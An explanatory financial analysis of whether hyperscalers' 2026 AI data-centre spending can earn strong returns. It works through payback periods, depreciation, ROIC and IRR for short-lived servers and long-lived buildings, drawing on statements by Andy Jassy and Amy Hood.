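# Short-lived data-centre equipment and the case for strong returns on hyperscaler AI spending

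## The argument in brief and the accounting it uses

Hyperscalers are the companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale, here mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, and sometimes Oracle. All of them are spending heavily on data centres for artificial intelligence. Most of the money goes on accelerators (chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium) and the servers and networking gear that go with them. This equipment lasts perhaps six years, while a data-centre building can last thirty or more.

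Executives and some analysts argue that the equipment's short life is a strength, even though the owner has to keep buying replacements. They say the equipment earns back its price in about three years, keeps earning for two or three more, and leaves a building that the company can fill again. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has given the fullest version of this argument and concludes that the spending will bring a high return.

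### How much the companies spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that a company will use for more than a year. The four largest hyperscalers spent a little over $400 billion on capex in 2025. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance tallied in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level.

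| Company | 2026 guidance, early in the year | 2026 guidance, October | Spent July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $78.7bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn | $45.2bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–740bn | $210bn |

Fitzgerald compiled the guidance in the table. Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from Bishop (2026), *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, which notes that the company had forecast more than $50 billion. Microsoft also cut its guidance for the year by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers. Amazon and Alphabet have both told investors to expect clearly higher capex in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely.

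Totals like these depend on what people count. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reaches as much as $828 billion for 2026 by adding SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI. Amazon's 2025 figure is $131.8 billion if it counts all purchases, or about $128 billion after subtracting sales of old equipment and incentive payments. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes that Amazon's $220 billion pays for robots and satellites as well as AI.

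### A worked example: $100 of servers

Suppose a hyperscaler buys $100 of servers. Customers pay to use them, and after paying for electricity, staff and repairs, the company has $33.3 in cash left each year for six years, or $200 in all. The example leaves out the cost of the building and assumes that the servers are busy from the first day and have no resale value at the end.

The payback period is the time an investment takes to earn back its cost in cash, ignoring interest. Here it is three years, which is why the example uses $33.3.

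The cost of the servers reduces profit more gradually than it reduces cash. Accountants spread the $100 over the servers' useful life, which is the number of years the company expects to use them, instead of charging it all against the first year's revenue. The yearly charge is called depreciation. Straight-line depreciation charges the same amount each year, so $100 over six years comes to $16.7 a year. Operating profit is revenue less running costs and depreciation, before interest and tax. Book value is an asset's cost less the depreciation charged so far.

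| Year | Cash in | Depreciation | Operating profit | Total cash in, less the $100 | Book value at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | −66.7 | 83.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | −33.3 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 0 |

The servers earn an accounting profit from the first year, long before they have paid back their purchase cost. At payback, half of that cost has not yet been depreciated.

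Useful life is an estimate that the company makes for its accounts. Economic life is the number of years for which keeping an asset running is worth more than switching it off or replacing it. The two can differ, and if these servers were worth switching off after four years, the last two rows of the table would not apply. Chips, servers and networking equipment usually have useful lives of five or six years and count here as short-lived assets. Land, buildings, and power and cooling systems are long-lived assets. Companies usually depreciate buildings and power and cooling systems over 15 to 30 years or more, but do not depreciate land, because it does not wear out.

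To get from profit to a return takes two more steps. Net operating profit after tax, or NOPAT, is operating profit less the tax on it. At a round tax rate of 20%, the servers' $16.7 becomes $13.3. Invested capital is the money tied up in the business, which at the start of the example is the $100. Return on invested capital, or ROIC, is the ratio of the two:

ROIC = NOPAT ÷ invested capital = 13.3 ÷ 100 = 13.3% in the first year.

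Whether 13.3% is good depends on the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require. If they require 10%, the servers need to make $10 in that year and they make $13.3, so the purchase creates value. If they require 15%, the purchase destroys value in that year. For a fast-growing company, analysts often prefer incremental ROIC, the increase in NOPAT divided by the increase in invested capital that produced it, because the results of a large old business can hide the return on new investment.

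ROIC measures the return in a single year, while the internal rate of return (IRR) covers the whole life of an investment. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, and a discount rate expresses how much less. At 10%, the first year's $33.3 is worth $30.3 at the time of purchase. The IRR is the discount rate at which an investment's future cash flows are worth exactly what it cost. For the $100 of servers, it is about 24% before tax if the cash arrives at the end of each year.

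Payback is the measure executives quote most readily, but it is the crudest of the three. Servers that failed on the last day of year three would have the same three-year payback as the servers in the table, yet their owner would have made no profit.

### Why investors ask about returns

Free cash flow is cash from operations less capex. Unlike operating profit, it doesn't spread the cost of equipment over several years through depreciation, so the full $100 counts in the year of purchase. In the first year of the example, operating profit is $16.7 and free cash flow before tax is minus $66.7. A company that buys a bigger vintage each year (all the equipment put into service in that year) can therefore report rising profit and shrinking free cash flow at the same time.

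In its annual results of 5 February 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that operating income, its name for operating profit, rose from $68.6 billion in 2024 to $80.0 billion in 2025, while free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion. Cash from operations rose by 20% to $139.5 billion, but capex, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, came to $128.3 billion. Amazon bought $131.8 billion of property and equipment that year and charged $65.8 billion of depreciation and amortisation, which also covers items such as media content. Much of the 2025 spending had therefore not yet been deducted from profit.

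In the same announcement, Jassy said that Amazon would invest about $200 billion in 2026 and that the company would "anticipate strong long-term return on invested capital", but he gave no percentage. The planned spending was about $60 billion more than the cash the business had generated the year before, so investors could see that free cash flow was likely to turn negative, as it since has. In exchange, they had a promise about the ratio of profit to invested capital, both measured years in the future.

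Jassy has defended the promise several times since. In Amazon's April letter to shareholders, he argued that the company was not spending "on a hunch" and recalled the first wave of cloud growth, when heavy capital spending also reduced free cash flow. At a planning meeting in 2014, a senior colleague asked why Amazon was in the cloud business at all. That business, Amazon Web Services, made $45.6 billion of operating income in 2025. The first wave is a fair precedent for patience, though Jassy grants that demand built up more gradually then.

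Investors have reacted inconsistently to Amazon's spending plans, and their reactions are weak evidence about the return on the servers. In July, Jassy raised the 2026 figure to $220 billion because memory chips had become more expensive, and the shares rose more than 9% in after-hours trading, according to Gerut (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. In October he repeated the figure and AWS reported faster growth than in July, but the shares at first fell 5%. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, attributes the fall partly to the spending and partly to weak advertising growth and a disappointing profit forecast.

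### Six claims and a conclusion

Jassy gave his reasons at greatest length on Amazon's results call of 30 July 2026, transcribed in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. The case, which also draws partly on the other companies' figures, consists of six claims.

1. Most of the spending goes on equipment that the company buys shortly before use. Alphabet, for one, told investors that servers and networking equipment took about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Jassy says that Amazon typically orders such equipment a few months before switching it on, and would hold back if the customers were not there. A mistake about demand should then leave the company with months of unwanted servers, and not years of them.

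2. The equipment pays for itself in under three years. Jassy's figure is "a little less than three years". It is an average across servers and networking equipment, so AI accelerators on their own could take more or less time.

3. It lasts five or six years. This is what turns payback into profit. In the example, a five-year life leaves $66.7 over and above the cost, and a sixth year brings that to $100. One year more or less at the end of a server's life changes the surplus by a third.

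4. Contracts cover most of that time. According to Jassy, customers now take most of Amazon's AI capacity on terms of at least five years. AWS had a backlog, meaning revenue that customers have contracted for but that it has not yet earned, of $496 billion in July. A customer who signed for five years of the example's servers, and who kept paying, would bring in $166.7 on a $100 purchase before the company had to find anyone else to use them.

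5. Margins hold as volume grows. One profitable batch of servers does not guarantee that the next thousand will do as well, since competition may push prices down. If the yearly cash from $100 of servers fell from $33.3 to $25, payback would stretch to four years and the six-year surplus would halve to $50. Jassy's answer, which CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* also reports, is that margins on AI are running slightly ahead of those on ordinary cloud services at the same stage. A useful test is the incremental margin: the increase in operating profit divided by the increase in revenue.

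6. The company reuses the building. Jassy expects a data centre to last more than thirty years, which leaves room for five or six generations of servers. Only the first generation has to wait for the building and bear its upfront cost. Later ones should earn more on each new dollar.

Jassy infers from this that revenue, free cash flow and ROIC will in time be "very compelling". The reasoning is sensible. If servers cost $100 and bring in $200 under contract, buying them is a good investment at any ordinary cost of capital, and if the company can repeat the purchase at the same margin in a building it already owns, the whole programme should be good too. But the claims depend on one another. A three-year payback leaves little time to profit if the equipment lasts three and a half years, and longer-lived equipment adds little if nobody will pay a decent price to use it in year five. Most of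 the evidence also comes from companies that have already committed the money.

The example also differs from the promise because the 13.3% is a return on servers already in use, whereas a whole company's invested capital includes land, half-finished buildings and equipment waiting for power. According to Amazon's April letter, the delay between paying for an asset and billing customers for its use is 6 to 24 months, depending on the component. While capex is growing quickly, a good part of the capital is not yet earning anything, and company-wide ROIC can look poor even if every server in service performs as Jassy says. How long that lasts depends heavily on how spending is split between machines and buildings.

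## Buildings and equipment as two separate investments

On Amazon's July call, according to StatementDog's transcript, Jassy treated the spending as two investments with different timetables. Amazon starts paying for a data centre about two years before it can put servers inside, but buys the servers and networking equipment only a few months before use. Revenue begins almost as soon as the building opens with servers running. The building should outlast several sets of servers.

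Amazon's April shareholder letter described a single cash cycle, with a delay of 6 to 24 months between spending the money and billing customers. In July, Jassy said the long delay applied to buildings and the short one to equipment, and drew a conclusion about risk: "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital."

The two accounts agree only roughly, since the shortest delay in the letter is six months and "a few months" sounds shorter. Part of the difference may be that the letter's delay ends at the first bill, while Jassy's ends when the equipment goes into service. The length of the delay matters because Amazon has committed money to servers that earn nothing during that time. According to the letter, much of the 2026 capex for AWS will bring in revenue only in 2027 and 2028.

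The two timetables help to explain Amazon's cash flow. In a boom, the company pays for buildings it cannot use yet and for servers to fill the ones it has just finished. Its free cash flow was minus $7.6 billion in the twelve months to the end of June, according to Fortune (2026), and minus $42.4 billion in the twelve months to the end of September, according to D'Innocenzio. Jassy had warned that free cash flow would be weak until the new data centres opened and their servers had run for a few years. His explanation is fair, but cash flow would look much the same at this stage if the servers were going to earn less than expected.

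### How the spending divides

Jassy did not say how much Amazon spends on each part, but Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, has given Microsoft's split. She gave it for the quarter to September 2025 on that October's call, which Microsoft transcribed, and for the quarter to June 2026 on the July call (transcript in Microsoft, 2026). The latest figure comes from 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*. The dollar amounts in the last two columns are calculated from the rounded shares.

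| Quarter | Microsoft's capex | Share on short-lived assets | Short-lived | Long-lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $34.9bn | about half | $17bn | $17bn |
| April–June 2026 | $41bn | about two-thirds | $27bn | $14bn |
| July–September 2026 | $45.2bn | about three-quarters | $34bn | $11bn |

Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled in a year. The rise in their share of capex, from half to two-thirds, is harder to interpret because Microsoft's capex includes finance leases, which are long leases counted much as if it had bought the property. Microsoft uses them mainly for large data-centre sites. They came to $11.1 billion in the 2025 quarter and $5.6 billion in the quarter to June 2026. Without them, the short-lived share rises only from about 73% to 77%. Most of the rise therefore came from Microsoft adding fewer leased sites in the later quarter, and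 the timing of such leases is uneven.

An accounting change has since pushed the equipment share in the same direction. In July 2026, Microsoft raised the useful life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease resembles a purchase if the building's useful life is 15 years, but it covers only three-fifths of a 25-year life. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore count as operating leases, which it leaves out of capex even though it still pays the rent. Suppose a company spends $67 on equipment and $33 on long-lived assets. If a third of the $33 becomes operating leases, the equipment share rises from 67% to 75%, even though the company occupies the same buildings.

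Higher equipment prices also raise the short-lived share of spending. Hood said the latest quarter's spending on short-lived equipment included more expensive memory and storage, so some of the increase did not buy more computing power.

Equipment's share of spending at Alphabet is about 65%, counting technical infrastructure only, which is close to Microsoft's share for the quarter to June. If the share were two-thirds at all four companies, their 2026 plans would put roughly $490 billion into equipment and $240 billion into long-lived assets. This is a crude estimate, particularly for Amazon, whose total includes satellites and robots, but it gives an idea of how much even a careful buyer of servers has to spend early on long-lived assets.

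### The value of ordering late

Hood made the case for flexibility most directly in July 2026, when the Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt. She answered that processors have relatively short lead times, so if demand changes, "you just slow down what is, in fact, the largest component". Land and construction are a smaller part of the cost, and she called that spending "actually quite flexible" too, since Microsoft can change the timing of building work or fill a site in stages. She used the phrase "late bind" for leaving the most expensive purchases until last.

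She had given related reasons in October 2025. Short-lived equipment lasts about as long as the contracts it serves, and Microsoft does not bring in the processors and storage for a large contract until the contract starts. Deliveries under big contracts are spread over several years, which gives the company time to check on the customer. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, added on the same call that a company that buys some chips every year, instead of filling all its space at once, gets newer models as they appear.

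A company that pays for a data centre can wait until it knows more about demand before deciding whether to install servers in it. Economists call this flexibility a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make a further investment.

Suppose two companies each finish a $50 building for the $100 of servers in the earlier example, which is close to the two-to-one split above. Demand then weakens. One company has already placed a server order it cannot cancel, while the other has not ordered yet. The table shows each company's result after six years, ignoring interest, upkeep and the building's remaining value.

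| Yearly cash the servers would bring in | Cash over six years | Result if already ordered | Result if not yet ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33.3 (demand holds) | $200 | +$50 | +$50 (buys) |
| $25 | $150 | $0 | $0 (buys) |
| $10 | $60 | −$90 | −$50 (does not buy) |
| $0 (demand stops) | $0 | −$150 | −$50 (does not buy) |

When demand stops altogether, the company that waited loses $50 and the other loses $150. The headline investment was $150 in both cases, but the company that waited could still decide not to spend two-thirds of it, so that $100 was never at risk.

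A company can be much less confident of demand when it starts building if it can order the servers later. Suppose that demand either holds fully or disappears. A company that must commit to everything at the start stands to gain $50 or lose $150, so it needs a 75% chance of success to break even on average. If it can wait to order the servers, it stands to gain or lose $50 and needs only a 50% chance. Investors who treat a hyperscaler's whole capex plan as a single commitment made today are overstating the risk.

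The option gives much less protection against a gradual fall in prices. Once the building is finished, the $50 spent on it can't be recovered, so the company only has to decide whether the servers will earn enough to justify their own $100. At a 10% cost of capital, that takes about $23 a year for six years. Yearly cash could therefore fall by almost a third, from $33.3 to $23, and ordering the servers would still make sense. At $23, though, the building and servers together would lose money over the six years. A company with finished buildings would be adding servers to a weakening market, and so would its competitors.

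The option also doesn't help with servers already running. If demand fails a year after installation, the owner has received $33.3 and is still $66.7 short of the servers' purchase price. Long contracts are meant to cover this risk, which is greatest for a fast-growing company because most of its equipment is new.

### How easily the companies could stop

At the present rate, a few months of orders is a lot of equipment. Microsoft's short-lived spending in the latest quarter was about $34 billion, so a mistake that took three months to correct could leave it with that much unneeded hardware. Jassy says that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, as D'Innocenzio reports, which is more than half a million in three months. Faster installation helps a little, because less equipment sits idle at any one moment. Microsoft says that over its last financial year it cut the time between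 the arrival of new GPUs and their first use by nearly half in its largest regions.

A company that wants scarce chips or memory may also have to commit to buying them well before it needs them, and cancelling could be expensive. Jassy did not say in July how much Amazon had already committed to buy from its suppliers. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether "a few months" refers to when Amazon commits to a purchase or only to when it makes the purchase.

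In April, customers had already reserved a significant part of the capacity of Trainium4, Amazon's next AI chip, about 18 months before it would be widely available. Anthropic and OpenAI have made multi-year commitments to Trainium covering several gigawatts. By July, customers had reserved most of the capacity that Amazon planned to add in 2027, and some of 2028's. These reservations are good evidence of demand, but they also oblige Amazon to supply the capacity. For reserved servers, Amazon has largely given up its option to stop in return for promised revenue, and the value of that trade depends on whether the customer can pay. Amazon can still hold back mainly on unreserved capacity, which by Jassy's account is a small part of the next year's plan.

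Buildings leave less room to adjust because the company has to start them so early. Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Jassy whether Amazon might start slowing its data-centre spending in 2027. Jassy pointed to the reservations, said that AI demand was still at a relatively early stage, and gave no sign of slowing. With a two-year lead time, a data centre begun in late 2026 will take its first servers in late 2028, and Amazon had reservations for only part of that year. In the terms of the example, each new site is another $50 that the company spends before it knows how much demand there will be.

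Competition makes it even harder to stop buying. The example assumes that demand for a company's services doesn't depend on its own spending, but a hyperscaler that stops buying may lose customers to a rival that continues. Alphabet kept spending heavily on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, even as its cash flow worsened. Amazon wrote in its April letter, "We're not going to be conservative in how we play this". An executive who thinks like that will probably wait for very clear evidence before cutting orders, and by then the company will have bought more servers than the example assumes. If rivals keep expanding in the meantime, the price of computing will fall for everyone, including the company that stopped.

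Hood and Nadella would reply that Microsoft has other uses for spare capacity. It sells to customers in many industries and countries, and its own products, such as the Copilot assistants, run on the same equipment as its cloud. If one large customer left, Microsoft could give the servers to another or use them itself. This is a good answer to the loss of a single customer, but it is less convincing for a general slump, when other customers and Microsoft's own products would probably need less computing too.

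### What an empty building costs

If the company does stop, it still owns the building. Over a 30-year life, the $50 building loses about $1.7 of book value a year. At a 10% cost of capital, the money tied up in it costs another $5, so leaving it empty for a year costs roughly $6.7, plus security and maintenance. On the same basis, leaving $100 of servers idle for a year costs $26.7, because they lose a sixth of their value each year. The company therefore loses much less if a building is finished before its servers arrive than if the servers arrive first. In October 2025, Hood said that Microsoft had for several years been short of space and power to house its chips, rather than short of chips.

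The company could therefore bear a pause of a year or two. In the example, the pause would cost about $13, and the company could then fill the building with newer servers. Hood relied on this when she said her confidence in using all of Microsoft's long-lived sites over 15 to 20 years was "very high". The company could lose the full $50 only if demand never returns to that site, or returns so late that the power and cooling systems no longer suit the equipment.

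Electricity can also add to the cost. Amazon has signed energy contracts to secure power for current and future operations. In the second quarter of 2026, it recorded a gain of about $600 million because some of these contracts had risen in value. They could also lose value, and a slump in AI could leave Amazon committed to buying more electricity than its data centres need.

### Memory prices and the cost of waiting

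Ordering late also exposes a company to price changes. Higher memory prices added $20 billion to Amazon's original $200 billion plan for 2026, without any increase in how much it planned to build. Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* quotes Jassy as saying that Amazon was still on pace to meet its earlier target of doubling its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027.

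If two-thirds of the original plan was for equipment, the extra $20 billion raised the cost of that equipment by about 15% on average over the year, with a larger rise in the second half if most of the increase came then. Servers that would have cost $100 now cost $115. If they still generate $33.3 of cash a year, they take almost three and a half years to pay for themselves instead of three.

Amazon can pass some of this on. When an analyst asked about inflation on the July call, Jassy said that new agreements take current costs into account, but that for existing agreements "those will be the prices" until the contract ends. If Amazon agreed a price before memory prices rose and bought the servers afterwards, it has to absorb the difference. Hood said that component prices were affecting everyone in much the same way and that Microsoft's newer contracts reflected them, which leaves Microsoft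 with the same problem on its older ones.

The effect would reverse in a slump. If the hyperscalers cut their orders together, memory and chips would probably become cheaper, and a company that had waited could fill its buildings for less. Late ordering works best when demand is uncertain and prices are likely to fall. In 2026 customers have reserved the hyperscalers' capacity in advance and prices have been rising, so there is a good case for buying the memory as soon as the customer signs. Amazon would give up little flexibility, since it already owes that customer the servers.

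## From a three-year payback to a rate of return

If servers bring in the same cash every year, their payback period and their life are enough to fix the IRR. Suppose they cost C and bring in c at the end of each year for n years. The IRR is the rate r at which those payments are worth exactly C today:

C = c/(1+r) + c/(1+r)² + … + c/(1+r)ⁿ = c × (1 − (1+r)⁻ⁿ)/r

The fraction at the end is the annuity factor, which is today's value of $1 a year for n years. Dividing both sides by c leaves C/c on the left, and that is the payback period:

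payback period = (1 − (1+r)⁻ⁿ)/r

This can't generally be rearranged for r, so people find r by trial or with a spreadsheet. Over six years, the annuity factor is 3.33 at 20% and 2.95 at 25%. A three-year payback needs a factor of 3, which corresponds to a rate of 24.3%. The table repeats the calculation for other equipment lives, using the earlier example of $100 of servers that bring in $33.3 a year.

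| Life of the servers | Total cash | IRR before tax | Gain from the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 | 0% | |
| 4 years | $133 | 12.6% | 12.6 points |
| 5 years | $167 | 19.9% | 7.3 points |
| 6 years | $200 | 24.3% | 4.4 points |
| 7 years | $233 | 27.1% | 2.8 points |
| 8 years | $267 | 29.0% | 1.9 points |

Years four and five add the most to the IRR, raising it from zero to almost 20%, and five-year contracts cover both. Each later year adds less, and even servers that lasted for ever would have an IRR of only 33.3%. The headline of Fortune's *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (2026) called the hardware worthless in three years, which would make the IRR zero. A reader commenting on the newsletter cloudedjudgement thought that servers might last ten years now that chips are improving more slowly. That would raise the IRR to 31%, only about seven points more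 than a six-year life would.

Another reader of cloudedjudgement tried to check Jassy's numbers and got a much lower return. The reader assumed that a $1 investment returns $0.33 a year for five years, divided the $0.65 surplus by five to get 13% a year, and guessed that the compound return would be about 10%. A compound return of roughly 10% would be right if the full $1.65 arrived at the end of year five. But a third of the investment comes back in the first year, and the IRR of these cash flows is 19.4%.

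The objection still has some merit. The owner earns the IRR only on money still invested in the servers, and has to reinvest the cash they generate. If Amazon could earn only 10% on that cash, $100 put into six-year servers would grow at about 17% a year overall, not 24%.

### A shorter payback or a longer life

The return depends even more on the payback period than on how long the servers last after year five.

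| Payback period | 4-year life | 5-year life | 6-year life | 8-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 22% | 29% | 33% | 37% |
| 3 years | 13% | 20% | 24% | 29% |
| 3.5 years | 6% | 13% | 18% | 23% |
| 4 years | 0% | 8% | 13% | 19% |

Cutting the payback from three years to two and a half adds more than eight points to the return on six-year servers, while keeping them for two extra years adds less than five. According to StatementDog's transcript of the July call, Jassy said AWS had a strong record of doing both and had already made meaningful progress on earlier break-evens. But if higher memory prices raise the cost of the servers to $115 and the yearly cash stays at $33.3, the six-year IRR falls from 24.3% to about 18.5%.

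Dolphin Research, which finds the logic of the spending sound, describes the years after payback as "largely pure profit", but that is true only of cash, and only if the capital cost nothing. With a 10% cost of capital, the first three years of cash are worth $83 at the time of purchase, $17 less than the servers' price. The servers take about 3.7 years to cover both their price and the cost of capital, or 4.3 years at 15%.

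### When the cash falls each year

Two batches of servers can have the same payback and the same life but very different returns. Suppose the servers bring in $40, $33, $27, $22, $18 and $15 over six years, instead of a level $33.3 a year. They still earn back their $100 in exactly three years. But the cash falls by about 18% a year and totals $155 instead of $200, so the IRR is about 17%. If the servers last only five years, the IRR is 14.5%.

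A long contract at a fixed price protects the owner from most of this. If the customer pays the full rate for five years and the servers bring in only $15 in year six, the IRR is 22%. Revenue in the final year is the same as in the falling case, but the return is almost five percentage points higher because revenue doesn't drop until then.

Servers rented on demand have no such protection. Jassy told a podcast in October that Amazon always keeps some capacity for on-demand customers, as 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026) reports. If a company quotes only a payback period, investors can't tell how much of its cash flow is steady and how much is likely to fall.

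### What "break even" might include

Jassy gave no calculation with the payback figure, and several things remain unstated:

- Whether the servers bear any of the cost of the building and its power supply. In October, according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, Jassy said that Amazon owns most of its capacity or leases it for long periods. Rent on a leased site is a running cost and would normally reduce the yearly cash. The cost of an owned site is capex, which a payback on servers could leave out.
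- Whether the cash is what remains after research, sales and administration. This matters for Trainium in particular, because Amazon pays to design the chip as well as to have it made.
- Whether the cash is before or after tax.
- Whether the company counts interest. If "break even" meant recovering the price plus 10% a year within three years, the servers would have to bring in about $40 a year, and their six-year IRR would be 33%.
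- When the three years begin. Amazon may pay for a server six months before using it, which would lower the IRR from 24.3% to 20.4% if cash came in only at the end of each year. But customers pay throughout the year, and for the servers alone that gain almost exactly cancels the delay.
- How Amazon averages AI servers with ordinary ones. If half the servers paid back in two years and half in 3.8, a simple average would be 2.9. With a six-year life, the slower half would return only 15%.

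There is some evidence on the last of these. Traderzeitung's *Amazons KI-Kalkül!* (2026) reports that John Felton, the finance chief of AWS, said in October that AI servers have a payback of three years. If he was using the same measure as Jassy, their payback is close to the average, and a large gap between the two kinds is unlikely. This matters more as AI takes a larger share of the spending.

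The answer can change a great deal depending on which costs are included. *Hyperscaler AI Capex*, an unsigned analysis from early 2026, models $500 billion of spending by Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, with $350 billion for servers and $150 billion for buildings. Revenue climbs over three years to $250 billion a year. From then on, the companies pay on average about $43 billion a year in running costs, $50 billion for research, sales and administration, $12 billion in tax and $25 billion for repairs and replacement parts. That leaves about $120 billion a year.

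The analysis gives a payback of 5.6 years. The other periods in the table are based on the same assumptions but leave out some of the costs.

| What the investor counts | Cost | Yearly cash | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, with running costs only | $350bn | $207bn | 1.7 years |
| Servers, with all yearly costs and tax | $350bn | $120bn | 2.9 years |
| Servers and buildings, with all yearly costs and tax | $500bn | $120bn | 4.2 years |
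| The same, with revenue building up over three years | $500bn | rising to $120bn | 5.6 years |

An executive and an investor could honestly report different payback periods for the same project. The executive's would be a little less than three years if it compared the full yearly cash with the cost of the servers alone, and the investor's would be almost twice as long if it included the buildings and the slow start.

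*Hyperscaler AI Capex* also describes the $120 billion as a cash yield of about 24% a year, which is easy to confuse with the 24.3% IRR in the example. A yield is one year's cash divided by the cost, so it does not account for the servers wearing out. If the servers last five years and the companies can then sell the buildings at book value, the IRR of the modelled cash flows is only about 2%. A sixth year of the same cash flow would raise it to about 6%.

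These low returns rest on a guess that each dollar of capex brings in 50 cents of revenue a year, so they are not evidence about Amazon's actual results. AWS's revenue in 2023 was 87 cents for each dollar it had spent over the previous four years, though some of that came from older equipment. At 60 cents, the modelled outlay would be recovered in about four and a half years.

BTW Media argues that investors need a breakdown of Amazon's spending by type of asset, since small errors about timing or useful life can change estimates by billions of dollars. Small differences in the payback period matter in the same way. If two-thirds of the $220 billion goes on equipment, a payback of three years rather than three and a half means about $7 billion more cash a year.

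### Adding the building

Suppose the three-year payback applies to the servers alone, and the $33.3 a year also has to cover the $50 building from the earlier example. The total outlay is then $150. If the building has no value after six years, the IRR is about 9%. That understates the return, since the building should last thirty years. If the building is still worth four-fifths of its cost, or $40, after six years, the IRR is about 13.5%.

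*Big Tech ROIC Analysis*, published by the investment newsletter beelicapital in August 2026, presents a more favourable model in reply to critics who thought the returns unattractive. The model assumes a total outlay of $100 with a three-year payback and a six-year life, which gives a pre-tax internal rate of return (IRR) of about 25% if there is no delay between spending and earning. It then assumes that two-thirds of the money goes on equipment, bought six months before it earns anything, and one-third on the data centre, paid for two years ahead. The average delay is one year, which lowers the IRR to 18%. A two-year delay on everything lowers it to 14%.

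The lead times are close to those Amazon has given. The model's weakness is that it applies the payback to the building as well as the servers. In the example, that would mean $150 of spending generates $50 of cash a year instead of $33.3.

The next table compares the two readings. The delays are six months for servers and two years for the building, and cash comes in at the end of each year.

| | IRR if the building is worth nothing after six years | IRR if it is worth $40 |
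|---|---|---|
| Servers and building pay back in three years, no delay | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| Servers and building pay back in three years, with delays | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| Only the servers pay back in three years, no delay | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Only the servers pay back in three years, with delays | 6.7% | 10.3% |

At a 10% cost of capital, the project is a very good investment on the first reading and borderline on the second. The choice of reading changes the result more than the delays do, but beelicapital examines the delays much more closely.

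Jassy's wording favours the narrower reading, since he gave the payback for the equipment alone. If servers and building together paid back in three years, the next $100 of servers in the same building would bring in $50 a year, pay for itself in two years and return more than 40%. Competitors would have a strong incentive to undercut a price that high, which also counts against the wider reading.

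A possibility between the two is that Amazon charges the servers a yearly rent for the building before working out their payback. At a 10% cost of capital, rent on a $50 building with a thirty-year life would be about $5.3 a year. The servers would then bring in $38.6 a year before rent and $33.3 after it. If the building kept $40 of its value, the IRR on the servers and building together would be about 18% with no delay.

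Six years is also a short period for judging a building. On the narrower reading, if Amazon filled the building with five sets of servers over thirty years, each costing $100 and bringing in $33.3 a year, the IRR would be about 14% without delays and 12% with them. Jassy is right that later sets do better, since each returns 24.3% on the cost of the servers. But that return leaves out the cost of the building, so it overstates what a new site will earn.

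beelicapital calls its own estimates conservative for two reasons. One is that a company pays for a building gradually over the two years, so the average delay on that part is nearer one year. This is correct, and raises the 18% to about 19%. The other is that the model assumes shareholders provide all the money, when Amazon could borrow some of it more cheaply. Borrowing can raise the shareholders' return, but it adds risk for them and does not change what the servers and building earn. It belongs in the cost of capital that investors compare with the IRR.

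The newsletter makes a bullish case but lists three risks: customers could default on their contracts, better chips could make the servers obsolete, or the industry could build too much. A default would reduce returns most in the early years. If a customer stopped paying after two years and the servers then brought in only $15 a year for the next four, the return on the servers alone would fall from 24.3% to about 9%.

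### How tax write-offs change the return

All these returns are before tax. beelicapital expects its 18% return to fall to the low teens after tax, but adds that accelerated depreciation under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 US tax law, makes the projects more attractive. The law lets a company deduct the full cost of servers and similar equipment from its taxable profit in the year they enter use. The depreciation in its published accounts does not change.

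Suppose the company with $100 of servers is taxed at 20%. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over six years, it deducts $16.7 from the $33.3 it earns each year, pays $3.3 in tax and keeps $30. If it can deduct everything at once, it immediately saves $20 of tax on its other profits, so the servers effectively cost it $80. It then pays tax on the full $33.3 every year and keeps $26.7.

| | Before tax | Deduction over six years | Immediate deduction |
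|---|---|---|---|
| Net cost at purchase | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| Cash kept each year | $33.3 | $30.0 | $26.7 |
| Payback | 3 years | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| IRR | 24.3% | 19.9% | 24.3% |
| Value created at a 10% cost of capital | $45 | $31 | $36 |

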